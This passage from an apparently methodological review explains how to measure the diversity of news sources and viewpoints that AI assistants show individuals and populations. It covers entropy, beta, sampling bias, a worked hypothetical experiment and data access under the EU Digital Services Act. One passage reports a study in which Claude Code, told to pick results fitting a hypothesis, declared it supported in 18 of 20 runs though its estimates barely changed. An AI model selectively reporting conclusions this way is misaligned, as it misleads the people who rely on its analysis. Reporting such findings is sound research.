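| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Similarity here is the Jaccard overlap across 174 choices of method. By this measure, Claude Code's analyses were as varied as those of the human teams, and it carried out about three times as many. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex also matched human diversity. Codex did match the human teams in the number of analyses, but its analyses were considerably more alike than theirs. Both agents also considered a narrower range of countries than the human teams did.

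Diverse methods did not guarantee diverse conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that declared it supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex the number rose only from 3 to 5. The effective number of conclusions is about 1.4 for both a 2 to 18 split and an 18 to 2 split, so it would not show Claude Code's reversal. A study of views therefore needs to report which views became more or less common, as well as how evenly they are spread.

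### One-sided questions to a balanced assistant

People can also limit the views they encounter by asking one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) randomly assigned 115 Americans to research a controversial topic with a conventional search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that gave references. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents: 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

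For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing opinion and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for the search engine and 15.0 for the chatbot. Adding references to the chatbot made no clear difference, with an average of 16.2.

The one-sided questions had little effect on what people wrote. In all three groups, essays leaned towards the writer's existing opinion by about 35 percentage points, and opinions did not change significantly. However, when participants later read one new article on each side, the chatbot users preferred the one that matched their opinion by a wider margin. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users.

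No direct replication appears to have been published, and the chatbots used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Tulane University (2025) describes a related study in which the wording of people's queries narrowed their results even when the search engine was unbiased.

People can also encounter views without adopting them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly over 4,088 conversations with AI models. The gap had narrowed in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public discussed the issues with each other. But a stable gap doesn't prove that the diversity of opinion was stable, because if everyone moved to their own party's average, the gap would stay the same while most of the variety disappeared.

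### Three ways to measure views

Researchers can measure views by coding positions, counting claims or comparing texts. Each method needs a slightly different way to separate individual diversity from differences between users.

Coding means assigning each statement a position, such as for or against. The entropy formulas then work as they do for sources, with positions in place of publishers. But using only a few positions hides people's reasons. Someone who opposes a road closure because of ambulances and someone who opposes it because of shop rents have the same position. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' test would also count nine statements for and one against as balanced, although the effective number of positions is 1.4. With two positions, the pool's effective number cannot exceed 2, so the measure cannot distinguish between people who already encounter both sides equally.

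Counting claims captures more detail. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 AI models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They divided the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models, at 2,621. The average for Google search results, using up to 40 web pages per topic, was 3,110. Newer models generally produced more diverse claims, and models produced more diverse claims when they could draw on web pages.

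More claims are not necessarily better, because a false claim raises the total as much as a true one, and trivia raises it as much as an argument. Two claims count as the same only if each implies the other, so "closures raised sales" and "closures raised sales by 5%" count as two.

Wright and colleagues had no user data, so their figures measure only collective diversity. The same entropy formulas would work if each claim were linked to a user, but small samples would exaggerate beta, as they do with sources. For example, two people who each encountered 100 claims drawn at random from the same 3,000 would have only about three in common.

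Text similarity needs no categories, but it can reflect a shared subject rather than a shared opinion. "The closure helped local shops" and "the closure hurt local shops" may have very similar embeddings. Rewording can also be mistaken for diversity. In the Danish study, AI rewriting made articles in the agency-dependent collection less similar, even though rewriting can leave out information from the original. Measures of variety within a single answer, such as the "response variety" measured for Google's AI Overviews, also don't capture differences between users.

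Similarity can still be split into individual and between-user parts. Let $\bar{C}_{\text{ind}}$ be the average cosine similarity of two passages drawn at random from the same person's exposure, and $\bar{C}_{\text{pool}}$ the average for two drawn from everyone's. If each embedding has length 1 and the same passage can be drawn twice, then

$$1 - \bar{C}_{\text{pool}} = (1 - \bar{C}_{\text{ind}}) + (\bar{C}_{\text{ind}} - \bar{C}_{\text{pool}})$$

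The left side is the variance of all the embeddings, the first term on the right is the average variance within each person's exposure, and the last is the variance between people's averages.

For example, suppose average similarity is 0.80 within people and 0.70 in the pool. The total spread is 0.30, made up of 0.20 within people and 0.10 between them. If an assistant lowers similarity within people to 0.75 and raises it in the pool to 0.72, the spread within people rises to 0.25, but the spread between them falls to 0.03 and the total to 0.28. Each person now encounters more varied text, even though the pool as a whole has become less varied.

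The between-user part, beta, can be different for views than for sources. If the four newspaper readers' different papers all print the same agency report, beta is 4 for sources but 1 for views. If the four share one paper, but two read only its conservative editorials and two only its liberal columnists, beta is 1 for sources but 2 for views. When each source has a single view, the views people get can't differ more than their sources do, so if everyone gets the same sources, they also get the same views. This may not hold when an outlet publishes opposed opinions or an assistant writes a different answer for each user from the same pages.

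## How should a study measure both kinds of diversity?

To measure both kinds of diversity, researchers need records that link sources to individual people, since totals per publisher give only collective diversity. They also have to decide whom to study, what to count and what to compare it with. Even with good records, a statistical bias makes each person's sources look less varied, and less like other people's, than they are.

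### Whom to study and what to count

The population should be the group whose common sources the study is investigating, such as the adults of one country. Pooling several countries would raise collective diversity simply because Germans and Brazilians read different newspapers.

The time window affects both measures. Suppose one person reads paper A in January and paper B in February, while another does the reverse. In each month, each person has one source and they share none, so the between-user factor (beta) is 2. Over the two months, both have the same two sources, so beta is 1. Every group in a study therefore needs a window of the same length. The windows should also cover the same dates, because an election or a disaster can lead everyone to read the same sources for a week.

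A study can use domains, owners or topics as its unit. Domains suit questions about who gets traffic, owners suit questions about who controls the news, and topics suit questions about what people have in common to discuss. Merging units, such as grouping domains under their owners, can lower individual diversity, collective diversity and beta, but never raise them. Studies with coarser units therefore tend to find people more alike.

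A study can check its results by repeating the analysis with a different unit. Nikolov and colleagues treated sports.yahoo.com and finance.yahoo.com as one website in their main analysis of university web traffic, then counted them separately. The results were very similar.

A study can count retrieved sources to learn how an assistant selects pages, cited sources to learn what users could notice, or opened sources to learn which sites received visitors. Because few people click on citations, a study of people's exposure should report citations and visits separately before combining them. It should also report how many answers had no web source, since dropping those answers would leave out much of what people read.

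A study that compares an assistant with a search engine has to measure the same kind of exposure on both. An assistant's citations correspond to the results a search engine displays, and visits from the assistant correspond to clicks on those results. Comparing citations with clicks would mix a difference between the services with a difference in what the study counts.

### The assistant alone or everything a person reads?

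An assistant can draw on fewer sources than a search engine and still broaden someone's reading. Suppose a person gets 30 articles a month through search, spread equally over six publishers. They then start using an assistant that cites three publishers equally often. The table shows the person's effective number of publishers after they start using the assistant, counting each citation as one article.

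| How the person uses the assistant | It cites three new publishers | It cites three of the original six |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 citations to the 30 articles | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Replaces 15 of the 30 articles | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Replaces all 30 articles | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Measuring the assistant alone would give three publishers in every case. The person's range may have grown from six or shrunk, depending on which publishers the assistant cites and how much search it replaces. Replacement can also take time, as Shi and colleagues found, so it could look like addition in a study that stopped after a month.

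The person whose figure falls from 6 to 5.7 still reads everything they read before. Their range looks narrower only because three publishers now make up a larger share of their reading, so a study should report volume alongside diversity.

### Weights and comparisons

A study of what citizens know should weight people equally, and a study of publishers' audiences should weight exposures equally. Each study should use the same weights to measure individual and collective diversity.

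The choice of comparison determines whether a study can attribute a difference in source diversity to the assistant. People bring different tasks to assistants and to web search, so a difference between the two could come from the tasks as well as the services. Comparing people with their own earlier habits has a similar problem, since a new job or an illness could change both their reading and their use of assistants.

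A randomised control group deals with both problems. Researchers can't easily stop people from using a popular chatbot, but they can recruit people who don't use one yet and give some of them access. They can also hide an AI feature from some users, as Agarwal and Sen did with Google's AI Overviews.

Even a randomised experiment shows only what happens when some people use an assistant. If most people in a country used one, publishers that lost visitors might close, block the assistant or license their content to its developer, and any of these would change which sources it cites.

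### Why identical users look different

Suppose an assistant picks every user's citations at random from the same 16 publishers, each equally likely. Users don't differ, so individual and collective diversity are both 16 and beta is 1.

If a study records four citations per user, and each citation is equally likely to come from any of the same 16 publishers, a user sees about 3.6 different publishers on average (16 × (1 − (15/16)⁴)). Across thousands of users, all 16 publishers appear about equally often. The study would therefore find low individual diversity and high collective diversity, even though users' sources differ only by chance.

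| Citations recorded per user | Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 16 | 1.1 |
| No limit (true values) | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Individual diversity with four citations is 3.5 rather than 3.6 because it is calculated from entropy, which accounts for publishers that appear more than once.

The bias can also create a false trend. If people go from four citations a month to eight, beta falls from 4.5 to 2.6, which looks like strong homogenisation. Assistants may well increase the exposure a study records, as they did at The Washington Post, so this error would tend to support the hypothesis the study is testing.

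The same bias hid a real trend in research on political polarisation. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress between 1873 and 2016. The speeches contained 508,352 different two-word phrases. Many were so rare that one party used them more often by chance, and standard methods counted these chance differences as partisanship.

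Without a correction, the speeches seemed no more partisan in recent years than in the past. With the correction, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Websites resemble phrases in this respect because there are many of them and most people visit only a few.

### Correcting for small samples

The simplest remedy is to sample the same number of exposures from every user. Nikolov and colleagues used samples of equal size because volume affected entropy differently in search, email and social media, so no single correction would have worked for all three.

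Equal samples remove the false trend in the table, but they don't recover the true values, and they can make beta less comparable between assistants. Suppose a second assistant picks citations at random from 1,000 publishers instead of 16. With four citations per user, its individual diversity would be 4.0 instead of 3.5, which hides most of the difference between the two assistants. Its beta would be about 250 instead of 4.5, although the true value is 1 for both.

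Ecologists face the same problem when they compare habitats, and use a method called rarefaction to calculate the expected number of species in a smaller sample. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses beetle counts from a young forest and an old one. The young forest's sample has 140 species among 976 beetles, and the old forest's has 112 among 237. A random 237 of the young forest's beetles would include only about 70 species, so the old forest has more species when the samples are the same size.

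Samples of equal size can still differ in completeness, the share of a habitat's beetles that belong to species already in the sample. A good estimate of completeness is one minus the share of sampled beetles that are the only one of their species in the sample. This gives 93% for the full sample from the young forest and 65% for the one from the old forest. Cutting the young forest's sample to 237 beetles, to match the old forest's, would lower its completeness only to about 85%, so the comparison would still miss more species in the old forest. Chao and Jost therefore compare samples of equal completeness.

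*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) extends both methods from counts of species to effective numbers. Researchers studying assistants could use them to compare individual users or whole groups. Groups of different sizes need the correction too, because the larger group's pool will include a greater number of rarely visited websites.

A study can also estimate the entropy that an unlimited sample would have. Chao (2016) explains in *My Entropy ‘Pearl’* that entropy is a simple function of how quickly new species, or in this case publishers, appear as a sample grows. If the last few dozen citations still include many new publishers, many more are probably missing, and the estimate rises. But four citations are too few for any formula to give a useful estimate. If all four come from different publishers, the assistant could be using 16 publishers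 or 16,000.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) has a simpler solution, because it is the chance that two random exposures come from the same source. Researchers can measure how often two different citations from one user share a source, and how often citations from two different users do. In the 16-publisher example, both chances are 1 in 16, so even four citations per user correctly show, on average, that users don't differ. The two citations should come from separate answers, because an assistant may avoid citing the same publisher twice in one answer. However, matches depend mostly on large sources and reveal little about small ones.

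### Shuffling the users

Researchers can also check for bias by shuffling the user labels. They pool all exposures, randomly reassign them to users while keeping each user's total the same, and recalculate beta. Repeating this many times shows how much users would appear to differ by chance alone. In the 16-publisher example, beta would be about 4.5 both before and after shuffling, so there would be no evidence that users differ.

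Gentzkow and colleagues ran a similar test by assigning parties to speakers at random. An unbiased method should then identify the party no better than chance, so any better result measures the bias.

Shuffling is a good way to test whether users differ but a poor way to correct the size of the difference. Suppose users are divided into 16 equal groups, and each group's citations all come from its own publisher. With four citations per user, individual diversity is 1, collective diversity is 16 and beta is 16, all correct. Shuffling would still give a beta of about 4.5. Dividing 16 by 4.5 to remove bias would give 3.6, which greatly understates the real differences.

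With assistants, shuffling whole answers is safer than shuffling single citations. The citations in one answer usually concern the same subject, so splitting them up would make the shuffled users' sources look more varied than chance alone would.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 400 adults in one country who don't use an AI assistant, and randomly give 200 of them access to one for a month. They record every news article participants open and every news publisher the assistant cites to them. The country has eight publishers, A to H, each with a different owner. The analysis gives each participant equal weight.

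To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each group contains 50 people with each of four reading patterns, and that people with the assistant open half as many articles as they otherwise would. The assistant shows everyone 20 citations to A and 20 to B. The counts per person are:

| Reading pattern | Articles opened, control group | Articles opened, assistant group | Citations shown, assistant group |
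|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 40 | A 20 | A 20, B 20 |
| 2 | B 20, C 20 | B 10, C 10 | A 20, B 20 |
| 3 | D 20, E 10, F 10 | D 10, E 5, F 5 | A 20, B 20 |
| 4 | A 10, B 10, G 10, H 10 | A 5, B 5, G 5, H 5 | A 20, B 20 |

In the control group, the entropies of the four patterns are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits. They average 1.125 bits, which corresponds to an individual diversity of 2.18. The group opens 8,000 articles: 2,500 from A, 1,500 from B, 1,000 each from C and D, and 500 each from the other four. The entropy of this pool is 2.73 bits, so collective diversity is 6.62. Dividing 6.62 by 2.18 gives a beta of 3.04.

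The assistant group has 12,000 exposures if a citation counts the same as an article. A receives 5,250, B receives 4,750, C and D receive 500 each, and the others receive 250 each, which gives a collective diversity of 3.73. Individual diversity is 2.88 when calculated from all 60 of each person's exposures. To match the control group, the researchers repeatedly draw 40 of the 60 at random and average the results, which lowers individual diversity to 2.85.

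To calculate the intervals, they draw 200 people at random from each group, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and recalculate every measure. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

| | Control group | Assistant group | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles opened per person | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| Articles and citations per person | 40 | 60 | +50% |
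| Individual diversity | 2.18 | 2.85 | +31% (+21% to +42%) |
| Collective diversity | 6.62 | 3.73 | −44% (−48% to −39%) |
| Beta | 3.04 | 1.31 | −57% (−58% to −55%) |
| Beta with shuffled users | 1.10 | 1.10 | None |
| Overlap: chance that items from two people match | 17.8% | 35.3% | +17.5 points (15 to 20) |

Volume has no interval because everyone in a group has the same amount, which wouldn't happen in a real study.

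The researchers resample people rather than articles because one person's articles tend to come from the same few publishers. Treating the control group's 8,000 articles as independent would make the interval for its collective diversity about a fifth as wide as it should be. Lee and colleagues also resampled readers in their analysis of the Washington Post experiment, and obtained a 95% interval of 1.46 to 2.58 for the increase in the audience's effective number of topics.

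In the invented study, each person's range of sources has widened while the population's has narrowed, so people must have become more alike. The shuffled figures show that members of the control group differ far more than chance would produce, while members of the assistant group differ only slightly more.

The size of the convergence depends on how much weight the study gives a citation relative to an opened article. The next table uses all recorded exposures, without equalising volume.

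| Weight of a citation | Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opened articles only) | 2.2 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

If only opened articles count, the assistant has changed none of the diversity measures, yet every publisher has lost half its visits. If a citation counts a tenth as much as an opened article, individual diversity still rises and collective diversity still falls, but by 9% instead of 44%. The researchers could be confident about the direction of each change in what people were shown, but not about its size.

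Random assignment would show that access to the assistant caused these changes, but not why. The assistant might favour A and B whatever people ask, or people might ask similar questions that A and B happen to cover. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need the questions as well as the citations.

### Where the records could come from

Browsing panels record much of what people read, including from sources other than assistants, and the records often begin before people started using an assistant. But they usually don't include the questions people ask assistants or the citations in the answers. The Comscore data that Shi and colleagues used also track households rather than individuals. If four members of a household each read a different newspaper, the data show one reader with four sources, which overstates individual diversity and hides the differences between members.

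Donated chat histories include the questions that browsing panels miss, and often the citations, but they leave out everything else the person reads. People willing to donate their conversations also may not be typical. Recruiting the same people for a browsing panel and a donation study would fill most of the gaps in both.

Companies can run experiments that outside researchers can't, because they control what each user sees. The Washington Post gave Lee and colleagues anonymous records under an agreement that bars them from publishing the reader-level data. The records identify browsers rather than people, so someone who searched on both a phone and a laptop would probably count as two readers. This understates individual diversity and overstates the number of people. Counting households has the opposite effect.

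### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act may soon give researchers a way to request such records from OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, a category for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's stricter rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

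Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the main duties under the Digital Services Act as assessing and reducing systemic risks, undergoing independent audits, publishing transparency reports and giving researchers access to data. The Act names media pluralism as a risk area, so they argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

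Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, access to data that are public on a service's interface. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the public data are unlikely to show what different users receive, and a study of individual diversity would need internal data requested under Article 40(4).

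AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, has already tried this with Google. It made one of the first requests under Article 40(4) in the week the access rules took effect in autumn 2025. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Those figures would measure the number of visits, but not how the visits are spread across publishers or users.

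It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only part of ChatGPT's user base. They think the rest of the chatbot could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, though this is untested.

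The Act also does not define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A table of how often ChatGPT cites each publisher would be enough to calculate collective diversity, but not individual diversity or beta.

OpenAI could fill that gap without releasing anyone's conversations. It could count how often ChatGPT cited each publisher to each user, run the researchers' code on those counts, and release only the averages and their intervals. The code would have to include the corrections for small samples, since nobody could apply them to an average afterwards.
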